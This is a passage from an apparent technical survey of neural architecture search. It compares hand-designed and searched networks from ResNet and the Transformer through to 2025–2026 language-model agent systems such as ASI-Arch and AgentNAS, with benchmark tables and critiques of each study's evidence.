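Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, separated these causes. Their team at Google included Barret Zoph, who had co-written the 2016 search paper. They took a ResNet with 200 layers and added modern training methods one at a time, followed by two small changes to the architecture:

| Change, added to those above | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
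| Original ResNet-200 | 79.0 |
| Smoother learning-rate schedule | 79.3 |
| 350 passes through the data instead of 90 | 78.8 |
| Averaging the weights over training | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing (less than full confidence in each label) | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | 80.6 |
| Random image distortions | 81.0 |
| Dropout before the final layer | 80.7 |
| Weaker penalty on large weights | 82.2 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 82.9 |
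| Adjusted first and downsampling layers | 83.4 |

Changes to training alone accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points. Two of them hurt at first. Longer training caused overfitting until the team added regularization. Dropout lowered accuracy until the team weakened the penalty on large weights, and this change then brought the largest gain in the table. A search that kept only immediately helpful changes would have rejected both longer training and dropout.

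Bello and colleagues also trained ResNets of many depths, widths and image sizes for the full 350 passes. After 10 passes, widening a network was the best way to enlarge it, but after 350, deepening it was much better. They therefore warned against deriving rules from short training runs, as RegNet's designers had done, or from small networks, as Tan and Le had done. Their own enlarged ResNets compare with EfficientNets as follows. The table counts multiplications and additions separately, so the figures are about twice the number of multiply-adds:

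| Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Weights (millions) | Operations (billions) | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-RS, 350 layers | 84.0 | 164 | 69 | 1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.0 | 43 | 38 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-RS, 420 layers | 84.4 | 192 | 128 | 2.1 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7 | 66 | 74 | 6.0 |

At equal accuracy, the ResNet does 1.8 times as much arithmetic as the EfficientNet but takes about a third of the time. EfficientNets filter each channel separately on large images, which takes little arithmetic but moves a lot of data in and out of memory. This memory traffic often limits speed on TPUs and GPUs. The EfficientNet search met its goal, but that goal was a poor measure of speed on these chips.

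The training recipes were similar but not identical. Bello and colleagues estimate that their image distortions would raise EfficientNet-B6's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points, too little to offset such a large difference in speed. They also made EfficientNets faster by using smaller images, but the ResNets stayed ahead.

### The Transformer, designed by hand in 2017

While Google's large searches for image networks and recurrent cells were running, eight researchers, most of them also at Google, designed the Transformer by hand. Vaswani and colleagues published it in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central operation, attention, lets each word draw information directly from every other word. From each word's vector, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for word i is

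Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If a word's query gives scores of 2 and 0 for two words, the softmax turns these into weights of 88% and 12%, so the output is mostly the first word's value. After each attention step, a feed-forward block of two ordinary layers processes every word separately.

Much of the Transformer's design came from earlier work. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks in 2014, and the skip connections around each block came from ResNet. The new step was removing the recurrence, which let the network process all the words of a training sentence at once. Training the large version took 28 GPU-days (3.5 days on eight GPUs), compared with 2,000 for the NASNet search. The Transformer figure, however, excludes all the versions that its designers tried and rejected. The search spaces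 of the time could not have produced the Transformer, because they contained no operation that compares every word with every other.

### The Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt

Three years later, people brought the same design to images with very few changes. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each image into square patches and treated the patches as words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network, called the Vision Transformer, starts with almost no built-in knowledge that neighboring pixels belong together, and has to learn it from data. Trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, it was a few percentage points worse than ResNets of similar size. Trained first on a Google collection of 303 million labeled images, it did better than the best convolutional networks:

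| Network | Designed by | ImageNet top-1 accuracy (%) | Training (TPUv3 core-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, huge | hand | 88.55 | 2,500 |
| Vision Transformer, large | hand | 87.76 | 680 |
| ResNet, 152 layers, four times as wide | hand | 87.54 | 9,900 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | search and scaling rule | 88.4 to 88.5 | 12,300 |

The huge Vision Transformer and the EfficientNet are almost equally accurate. Their training computation differs greatly, but they were also trained differently. The EfficientNet learned from the 303 million images without their labels, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that schedules and optimizers also affect efficiency. The large Vision Transformer and the ResNet trained on the same labeled images, so the 15-fold saving between them is better evidence that the Vision Transformer's architecture is more efficient.

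Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, then investigated how much of the Transformer's advantage on images came from attention. They started with ResNet-50 and borrowed one design choice after another from Swin, a Transformer that restricts attention to small windows of the image, without using attention itself. Each figure is an average over three seeds:

| Step | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
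|---|---|
| ResNet-50, old recipe | 76.1 |
| Modern recipe, similar to Swin's | 78.8 |
| More of the blocks in the third stage | 79.4 |
| First layer cuts the image into patches | 79.5 |
| Channels filtered separately, and more of them | 80.5 |
| Blocks wide in the middle, narrow at the ends | 80.6 |
| Filtering moved to the start of each block | 79.9 |
| 7-by-7 filters instead of 3-by-3 | 80.6 |
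| One activation function per block | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalization layers, of the Transformer's type | 81.5 |
| Separate layers to shrink the image | 82.0 |

An activation function is the simple nonlinear function that a layer applies to its results. Moving the filtering layer lowered accuracy, but it also cut computation and prepared the network for larger filters. The last change made training fail until the team stabilized it with extra normalization wherever the image shrinks. The finished network, ConvNeXt, passed Swin's 81.3% accuracy at about the same computation, and the training recipe alone provided 2.7 of the 5.9 points gained. Liu and colleagues point out that other researchers had studied each of the network's components over the previous decade, but never all together.

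Search still had a strong entry in EfficientNetV2, Tan and Le's 2021 successor to EfficientNet. Each network in this comparison keeps its own recipe and image size:

| Network | Extra training images | Multiply-adds (billions) | Images per second | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | none | 37 | 55 | 84.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, small images | none | 34 | 147 | 84.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | none | 53 | 84 | 85.7 |
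| ConvNeXt-L, large images | none | 101 | 50 | 85.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 14 million | 53 | 84 | 86.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, large images | 14 million | 45 | 96 | 86.8 |

When trained without extra images, the searched EfficientNetV2 was more accurate and faster than the closest hand-designed ConvNeXt. With extra images, the two were equally accurate and ConvNeXt was slightly faster.

Bello and colleagues report that the record ImageNet score in early 2021 was 90.2%, set by an EfficientNet trained with a new way of learning from unlabeled images. In 2022, Google's CoCa, a Transformer trained on images and captions, reached 91.0%. General models that handle both text and images have since replaced ImageNet classifiers at the frontier.

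### Evolving the Transformer

Google researchers So, Liang and Le (2019) tried to improve the Transformer by search in *The Evolved Transformer*. They designed a space of about 7 × 10¹¹⁵ architectures to include the Transformer, which they used to seed the first population. They scored candidates on English-to-German translation. They found no smaller task that predicted success on this one, so they saved computation with hurdles, which candidates had to pass to train for longer. Every candidate trained for 60,000 steps. After the first 5,000 candidates, those that beat the population's average trained for another 60,000, and after 5,000 more candidates, those that also passed a second hurdle trained for a further 120,000. Over 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed the first hurdle, so the search took 979 million steps instead of the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate fully. With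 270 workers, the search had about 56 rounds.

In smaller trial searches, those that began with the Transformer reached a perplexity of 4.50, compared with 4.75 for the Transformer itself. Searches that began with random architectures reached only 5.23, so without the human design the program did worse than people had done. The winning architecture of the main search kept much of the Transformer's layout and added wide convolutions, parallel branches and gates, all of which people had invented before. It translated better at every size, but its lead shrank as the models grew:

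| Weights (millions), Transformer and evolved version | Transformer, BLEU | Evolved Transformer, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 and 7.2 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| 61 and 64 | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| 125 and 131 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| 210 and 222 | 28.8 | 29.0 |

The Evolved Transformer slightly beat the Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights (131 million against 210 million). A version with more layers set a record BLEU score of 29.8, just above the 29.7 of a hand-designed convolutional model. Large general language models have since replaced specialized translation models like these.

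### How much energy the search used

This search became a standard example of AI's environmental impact. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated the search's emissions at 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson and colleagues, 2021) put the figure at 3.2 tons, 88 times lower. Patterson's team worked at Google and included So, Liang and Le, so it had access to the real data but also an interest in the result.

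The published details of the search support the lower figure. So and colleagues report that 300,000 steps took 10 hours on one TPU chip. At that rate, 979 million steps took about 32,600 chip-hours. Patterson and colleagues' total of 7.5 megawatt-hours implies a plausible 230 watts per chip, including the data center's overhead.

Strubell and colleagues had instead assumed that 300,000 steps took 84 hours on eight GPUs, as they do for the large Transformer. The candidates were the smaller base size, which took about 36 hours for the same number of steps on those GPUs. Each worker also had one chip instead of eight, so it processed an eighth as much text per step. Together these differences account for a factor of 8 × 84/36 = 18.7. Patterson and colleagues attribute this part of the error to a misunderstanding of the search. Google's more efficient chips and data centers explain the remaining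 factor of almost 5. Patterson and colleagues also estimate that training GPT-3 once took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 170 times as much as the whole search.

The search was still expensive for a university. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) repeats a 2019 estimate that it cost up to $150,000. The paper's own method, a version of DARTS, cost about $1,250 per run on eight GPUs and found architectures slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four runs.

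### Which changes to the Transformer carry over

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the Transformer, but the most widely used language models contained few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues rebuilt many of these variants in one codebase and compared each with a Transformer of 223 million weights, keeping the training settings and either the size or the computation about equal.

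Narang and colleagues report that most changes to the Transformer did not help. The new architectures, which included the Evolved Transformer, generally performed poorly, with a few exceptions such as models with many more weights. Most hand-designed changes also failed, so the result is not specific to search. Averaging several softmaxes, which had set the Penn Treebank record in 2017, still improved results but made the model almost 40% slower. Most of the successful changes were small, added weights or computation, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

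One objection is that a new design may need its own training settings. The team tested this on the Universal Transformer, a hand-designed variant that applies the same block repeatedly. With the standard settings it had a loss of 2.40, against 2.18 for the ordinary Transformer, so they tried 25 more configurations to try to close the gap. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

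*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reports a similar result five years later for 20 newer changes, tested in models with 1.2 billion weights. Only two passed a significance test corrected for 20 comparisons. At 3 billion weights, one of those two failed to train with each of three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The paper also notes that perplexity does not reliably predict how well models do on actual tasks. Both findings are a problem for architecture search, which normally selects architectures by the scores of small models.

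### Primer: searching below the level of layers

In *Primer*, So et al. (2021) took more care to find a result that would carry over. They searched for programs made of simple operations such as addition, logarithms and matrix multiplication, with no ready-made attention. In a space this open, 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer broke down within five minutes of training, so the team again seeded the population with the Transformer. They scored each candidate by its perplexity after a fixed amount of computing time, so a change that doubled the time per step could still win if the model learned enough from each step. Early stopping cut the average test from 24 TPU-hours to about 1.1, so 25,000 candidates took roughly 1,150 TPU-days.

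People then had to identify which changes were useful. The winning program multiplied some signals by −1.12, which made no difference, and shared weights between queries and keys, which generally hurt performance. Two changes helped reliably across codebases. One replaces the feed-forward block's usual activation function, max(0, x), with its square. The other adds a short convolution after the queries, keys and values, so each word's vector also includes information from the two words before it.

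At 500 million weights, in a codebase that the search had not used, Primer matched the quality of the original model with 4.2 times less computation. At 1.9 billion weights, it matched a Transformer set up like GPT-3 with a third of the computation. Primer's developers, So and colleagues, found that its savings grew with scale, whereas the Evolved Transformer's had shrunk. These comparisons are the developers' own, and the largest models tested are small by present standards.

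### Swish, gates and the Lion optimizer

The searched component with the widest reach may be an activation function. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched over combinations of simple functions and selected Swish:

swish(x) = x · σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Swish is close to x for large positive x and close to 0 for large negative x, with a smooth dip in between. The search tested it widely and drew attention to it, but Hendrycks and Gimpel had already proposed the same function in 2016, and Elfwing and colleagues had used it in reinforcement learning earlier in 2017.

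Language models use Swish inside a gate. An ordinary feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix and applies an activation function. A gated block multiplies the input by two matrices, applies the function to one result, and multiplies the two results together element by element:

(xU) ⊙ swish(xV)

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's designers, compared such blocks by hand in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), keeping the number of weights and the computation equal. Lower log-perplexity is better:

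| Feed-forward block | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| max(0, x), no gate | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU, a hand-designed function | 1.633 |

Without a gate, Swish was no better than the old function. Most of the gain came from the gate, which people had designed, and GELU worked as well inside it as Swish did. Narang and colleagues confirmed that gates with either function improved results without slowing the model, which few of the other changes they tested did. SwiGLU, the gate with Swish, later became the usual choice in open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek.

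Search also produced an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. It belongs to the training recipe, not the architecture. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, evolved short programs much as AutoML-Zero had, but started from the standard optimizer, AdamW. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days. The researchers then removed redundant lines from the winner by hand and arrived at Lion:

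c = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λ · w)

m ← β₂ · m + (1 − β₂) · g

Here g is the gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the step size, and λ a penalty on large weights. Lion uses only the sign of c, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from the penalty. It needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. Lion raised the accuracy of Vision Transformers on ImageNet by up to 2 points, and Google adopted it for models that predict ad clicks. Developers of large language models have mostly stayed with AdamW or moved to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024 that Moonshot AI adapted to train Kimi K2.

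### Fitting language models to hardware since 2024

Recent searches for language models mostly start from a good model and make it faster. In *Puzzle* (2024), Bercovich and colleagues at NVIDIA took Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, and prepared lighter substitutes for the parts of each layer. There were 6 options for attention and 9 for the feed-forward block, including leaving the part out. These options can be combined into 54⁸⁰ networks (about 10¹³⁸), but there are at most 80 × 15 = 1,200 parts to train. Each substitute learned to imitate the part it replaced, separately from the others, so all of them could train in parallel. The program then scored each substitute in the original model, and an optimization method picked the combination with the best total score within limits on memory and speed. This assumes that the effects of separate substitutions roughly add up. The resulting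 model, with 51 billion weights, generated text 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4% of its accuracy after further training.

*Jet-Nemotron* (2025), also from NVIDIA, combines automated search with hand design. The team kept the feed-forward weights of a trained Qwen model and used shared weights to find which layers most needed full attention, whose computation grows with the square of the text's length. Only two layers kept full attention. For the other layers, the team compared existing substitutes, designed a better one by hand, and used a program to tune its dimensions to the GPU. On very long texts, the model with 2 billion weights generated words about 50 times as fast as a Qwen3 model of similar size.

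In *STAR* (2024), researchers at Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, first evolved small models from a general description of layers. They reported that these models needed up to 90% less memory than a Transformer while generating text. For its LFM2 models of 2025, the company changed the search to score candidates on many practical tasks and to measure speed and memory use on the target processors. The search allowed more complex designs, but the winning one had 10 blocks of short, gated convolutions and 6 of attention. More elaborate substitutes for attention didn't improve the result enough to be included.

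A few components of the open-weight models of 2026 came from search, and in some models search also chose the operation for each layer. The clearest example is Super Apriel, where a search decides which layers keep full attention. SwiGLU remains common, though people had proposed its activation function before a search found it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use the squared activation function from Primer, which is more plausibly a discovery of search, since So and colleagues knew of no earlier success with it in Transformers. Like Primer, Qwen3.5 has short convolutions on queries, keys and values, but they are part of a hand-designed layer that was developed separately. People designed the main structure of these models, including attention, skip connections and the division of feed-forward blocks into many "experts" of which only a few run for each word.

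## Language-model agents that propose architectures (2025 to 2026)

In the searches described so far, people defined in advance which architectures the program could propose. A language model can instead write each candidate as code, so it can propose any network that it can program and that fits the surrounding training software. It can also draw on the research papers and working code in its training text. Random programs are generated without this knowledge, and most of those in Primer's open search space soon failed.

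A language model can also use more of each result than the 2016 controller, which received one number per candidate. An agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, can read the training curve, the error messages and the scores on separate tests, and suggest why a network failed. People arrived at ResNet through this kind of diagnosis. If agents can do this well, a search might find much better architectures in the same number of rounds.

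### Linear attention

Two of the largest agent searches worked on the same problem. Besides needing computation that grows with the square of the text's length, a Transformer has to keep a key and a value for every word. Linear attention replaces this growing store with a matrix S of fixed size. For each word, the network adds the product of the key k and the value v to the matrix, and then reads from the matrix with the query q:

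S ← S + k vᵀ

output = Sᵀ q

Computation now grows only in proportion to the sequence length, but a fixed-size matrix can't keep all entries separate, so new ones blur old ones. For example, if the matrix returns 3 for a key of length 1 and the network stores 5 under the same key by simple addition, the matrix then returns 8. DeltaNet, a hand-designed network, first reads the old value and adds only the difference of 2, so the matrix returns 5. Gated DeltaNet adds gates that let old entries fade. Mamba2, another hand-designed network, also lets its memory fade, at a rate that depends on the input.

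### ASI-Arch: 1,773 variations on DeltaNet

In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-Arch, a system of agents that redesigned the DeltaNet layer. In each cycle, an agent called the Researcher receives one of the ten best designs so far, four more from ranks 11 to 50, and summaries of earlier experiments. It also receives three entries, chosen to match weaknesses seen in testing, from a library of about 150 that people had distilled from some 100 papers. It then writes a rationale and the code for a new layer. Checks reject proposals that repeat old ideas or contain obvious errors. The Engineer trains the network and repairs code that crashes. The Analyzer then compares the result with those of similar designs and writes down what seems to have helped. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

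People still required each new layer to fit into the same network with the same inputs and outputs, and its computation to grow more slowly than the square of the input length. Training loss, benchmark results, and a language model's opinion of qualities such as novelty and elegance each made up a third of a candidate's score.

The main search tested 1,773 candidates with about 20 million weights each and took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or some 420 GPU-days. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues trained about 150 of them again with 340 million weights, and 105 did better than both DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. In the table, the last three columns give average accuracy in percent:

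| Architecture | Designed by | WikiText perplexity | 8 tests used in the search | 6 new tests | All 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | hand | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | hand | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | hand | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | agents | 16.26 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |
| PathGateFusionNet | agents | 16.18 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
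| ContentSharpRouter | agents | 16.05 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| HierGateNet | agents | 16.65 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | agents | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |

The best new design improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2. It gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the six new tests.

The accuracies are also noisy. Gated DeltaNet is an established improvement on DeltaNet, but here it scored 0.58 points lower, mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on a single test. A lead of 0.97 points from one training run is therefore weak evidence that a design is better. Perplexity is less noisy because it averages over many more predictions, and all five new designs had lower perplexity than DeltaNet and Mamba2, although HierGateNet barely beat Mamba2. Some of the improvement is probably real.

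The five new networks processed 18% to 32% less text per second than DeltaNet during training and needed 42% to 99% more memory. All the networks trained on the same amount of text, but in the time the new networks took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more. The new networks read prompts at only a little over half DeltaNet's speed.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the ideas in every design by origin. It attributed about 52% to the library of papers and 38% to the system's own experiments, and classed 10% as original. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from experiments rose to 45% and the original share fell to 7%. The sorting is rough, since it relies on one language model's guesses about where another's ideas came from, but it fits the successful designs, which mostly combined gates and convolutions that people had used for years.

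### Why the number of discoveries grew in a straight line

Xu and colleagues report that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and they conclude that more computation reliably brings more discoveries. But a design counted as a discovery if it beat the old baselines, even if the system had already found a better one, so the count would also grow linearly if every attempt had the same chance of success. With 340 million weights, the 105 designs scored between 42.4% and 44.6%, compared with 42.1% for Gated DeltaNet.

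The best design matters more to a user than the number of good ones, but its score rose much less steadily. Xu and colleagues reran the whole system twice with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for 120 results each. In the first rerun, the best score was 2.35 out of 3 after both 20 and 100 results, and 2.52 after 120. The second rerun ended at 2.43. A third run used a library compiled by GPT-5.5 instead of by people and ended at 2.55. Its 0.03 lead over the first rerun is smaller than the 0.09 difference between the two reruns with the same setup, so it doesn't show that either library was better.

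The search's 1,773 experiments were also only partly sequential. Many processes ran in parallel and drew on a shared pool of the 50 best designs, which did not change for the first 200 experiments and was then updated after every 50. The system therefore had about 30 chances to build on new designs, somewhat fewer than the 44 rounds of the NASNet search. About 78% of the successful designs found after experiment 900 had a parent from the first 900. Most of these later successes were new branches from early designs, and few continued a long line of improvements.

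The checks and repairs around the language model made it more productive. Xu and colleagues gave ASI-Arch and OpenEvolve, a general program for evolving code, the same model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced a valid design in 37.4% of attempts and OpenEvolve in 8.3%. ASI-Arch's best design reduced the training loss by 6.4%, compared with 0.9% for OpenEvolve's, but it came from a pool of about 4.5 times as many valid designs.

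### A team of sixteen agents

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used far fewer experiments and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They started from Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a hand-designed 2026 network that controls erasing and writing separately. They used 16 agents, all running on the same model, and gave each a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, memory caches or streaming algorithms. Each agent kept private notes and the history of its own work, and could read a shared record of every proposal, review and result.

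In each of 80 iterations, a program selected one agent to make a proposal. Two language-model reviewers checked the proposal's mathematics and then its novelty. If the proposal passed, the agent revised it, another agent wrote the code, and the new network was trained from scratch. The proposing agent then compared the result with its prediction and recorded its conclusions. Up to eight of these investigations ran at once, but the agents made their proposals one at a time to avoid repetition. Each agent therefore had access to the ideas the others were testing, though not always to the results.

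After every agent had taken one turn, the program selected the one with the highest value of

average reward + 0.25 · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of attempts by the whole team and n the number by that agent, with older attempts counting less. An attempt earned a reward only if it beat the best design known when it began. If the team has made 16 attempts, an agent with one attempt gets a bonus of 0.42 and an agent with four gets 0.21. The more experienced agent is selected over the other only if its average reward is at least 0.21 higher. This rule gives successful agents more turns without abandoning those that have had few chances.

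Liu and colleagues scored each design by its improvement over GDN2 on text prediction, common-sense questions, and retrieval (finding a fact in a long text). They divided each improvement by a fixed scale based on how much that measure varied, then averaged the three results. GDN2 therefore scores 0, and the older Gated DeltaNet scored −1.29. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they gave every design the same amount of training computation, so a network that needed more arithmetic per word trained on less text.

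Of the 80 proposals, 63 led to a fully tested network with about 150 million weights. Judging by the budgets in the paper, training all 63 took about a third more arithmetic than training one of the larger networks that Liu and colleagues used to check the winning design.

### How five proposals led to Context-First DeltaNet

The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), came from iteration 68 and scored 1.04. It adds a vector m to the matrix of GDN2. The vector contributes the same information to every query, while the matrix's contribution depends on the query. For each word, the two together predict the value that the network should store, and δ is the error of that prediction. The network first corrects the vector, and the matrix then learns from the error that remains:

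m ← m + (c/κ) δ

δ′ = (1 − c²β/κ) δ

S ← S + (1/κ) a δ′ᵀ

Here a is an address derived from the word's key, c is a learned weight, β is the average erasing strength, and κ is a number that keeps the corrections at the right size. If c²β/κ is 0.1 and the error is 4, correcting the vector removes 0.4 and leaves 3.6 for the matrix.

The agents reached this design in steps. An agent with a background in linear attention added the vector, building on earlier human work. A second agent let the network learn a reference point for its addresses, which determines what the vector represents. A third, with a background in adaptive filtering, noticed that moving the reference point changed the size of the corrections, and added κ to compensate. The next version corrected the matrix before the vector. It predicted text better but did worse on common-sense and retrieval tasks. An agent with a background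 in predictive representations examined this trade-off and reversed the order, which produced CFDN.

This process resembles human research more than the earlier searches did. Each change responded to an earlier result, and the last one came from a partial failure that a program keeping only improvements would have discarded. Running all 63 designs at once could not have produced this sequence, because four of its five changes were made to designs that did not exist when the search began.

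The result also held up in larger networks. The table compares CFDN with three hand-designed networks at 1.3 billion weights and equal training computation, including Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). The last three columns give accuracy in percent:

| Architecture | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common sense | Retrieval, artificial texts | Retrieval, real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
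| Gated DeltaNet | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73 | 54.99 | 33.17 |
| KDA | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90 | 59.11 | 32.47 |
| GDN2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65 | 66.86 | 32.52 |
| CFDN | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53 | 67.29 | 33.41 |

CFDN did best in every column. Human designers had lowered perplexity by 0.22 on WikiText and 0.82 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, when they moved from Gated DeltaNet to GDN2. The agents lowered it by a further 0.31 and 0.18. The two improvements are similar in size, though each network was trained only once.

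### One run for each kind of team

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the team's organization to find out which ones mattered. In one version the agents had no special backgrounds, in another they lost their private notes after each iteration, and in a third they simply took turns. Every version had 80 iterations. The last column counts only designs derived from an earlier candidate when both had complete scores:

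| Team | Best score | Networks fully tested | Designs that beat their parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 | 63 | 9 of 41 |
| No backgrounds | 0.54 | 67 | 12 of 42 |
| No private memory | 0.56 | 65 | 5 of 32 |
| Agents take turns | 0.76 | 68 | 15 of 46 |

They conclude that backgrounds, private memory and the selection rule all help, but they ran each version only once. The full team improved on a parent design in 22% of cases, compared with 29% without backgrounds and 33% when the agents took turns. Its advantage was a higher best score, which came from one exceptional network that a second run might not have found. The version without backgrounds did not improve after iteration 22, which could be a real limit or bad luck.

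The score is also a problem because it relied on a simplified retrieval test. The three scales, worked out from the published results, imply that about three quarters of CFDN's 1.04 came from retrieval. During the search, the retrieval test gave the network the first part of the answer and corrected the network after every later part. CFDN scored 50.0% on this test, compared with 28.9% for GDN2. When the networks had to write the whole answer themselves, CFDN scored only 29.8%, compared with 25.8% for GDN2. On the easiest task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), this change reduced CFDN's score from 98% to 1% and GDN2's from 25% to 19%. The search had partly found a design that suited the simplified test. The differences between the teams rest on the same score, so they may partly reflect which team came across such a design.

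### Agents against classical optimizers

Neither of these studies compared agents with the older search programs they might replace. A small project called autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, made this comparison easy. In it, an agent edits the training code of a language model with about 50 million weights, trains the model for five minutes, looks at the result and tries again. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each on one GPU and ran each method with three seeds.

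Most of the methods could change only 14 settings in the code. Four of these, such as the number of layers, concern the architecture, and the other ten concern training. One kind of agent could rewrite the code freely. The classical methods included CMA-ES, which samples settings from a bell-shaped distribution and then shifts and reshapes it toward the better results, and TPE, which estimates where good settings are more common than bad ones. Scores are in bits per byte, a measure like perplexity for which lower is better. The untuned code scored about 0.991.

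| Method | Free to change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | all the code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | all the code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | all the code | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 |
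| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents alone do not beat the best classical method, which is true of the weaker models. The agent with Claude Opus 4.6 tied with TPE, coming within 0.0002 of it, far less than the variation between seeds. The agents worked without tools for looking up papers or documentation, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode switched off.

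The winner, Centaur, combines both approaches. CMA-ES makes most of the proposals, but in 30% of trials the language model receives the center, size and shape of the cloud along with recent results, and may replace the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested a batch size of 61 and full attention in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and replaced full attention with short-range attention, which needs less memory. CMA-ES could have found these advantages only by trial and error. But when Qwen3.5-27B made 80% of the proposals, the score worsened to 0.9902, almost as bad as that of the untuned code.

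Random search did much worse here than in the DARTS space in 2019. More than half of its trials ran out of memory, while TPE and CMA-ES soon learned which settings to avoid. All the methods ran several hundred trials one after another, which gave them many more chances to learn than the 16 rounds used in 2016 did.

### A search space written by a language model

Agents did better against conventional search when they built the search space for it. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* describes AgentNAS, in which a language model first proposes up to 160 architectures, in batches of up to eight, and the best becomes the seed. The model then divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. Finally, a conventional program tests up to 160 combinations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, including some results set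 by experts' designs.

In the final phase, random search and aging evolution each won on three of six tasks. As in 2019, the strategy made little difference once the space was good. But this time the language model had designed the space, and it mattered a great deal. The table gives the errors of random search in that space and in einspace, a space that people had built from basic operations:

| Task | einspace, 1,000 candidates (%) | AgentNAS space, 160 candidates (%) |
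|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99 | 0.46 |
| CIFARTile (tiled CIFAR-10 images) | 69.10 | 11.28 |
| Chesseract (results of chess games) | 38.54 | 33.51 |

The AgentNAS figures leave out the architectures the model had already tried while looking for a seed, but even with those included, the total is far below 1,000.

The language model improved its designs quickly at first and then stalled. Its developers suggest that each proposal is close to an independent sample, so the model doesn't systematically test how several choices work together. On several tasks, switching to conventional search at that point gave a better network than using the same budget for more proposals. Over ten seeds, applying conventional search to the model's best design significantly improved results on three of six tasks. On CIFARTile, for example, it lowered average error from 10.3% to 9.1%.

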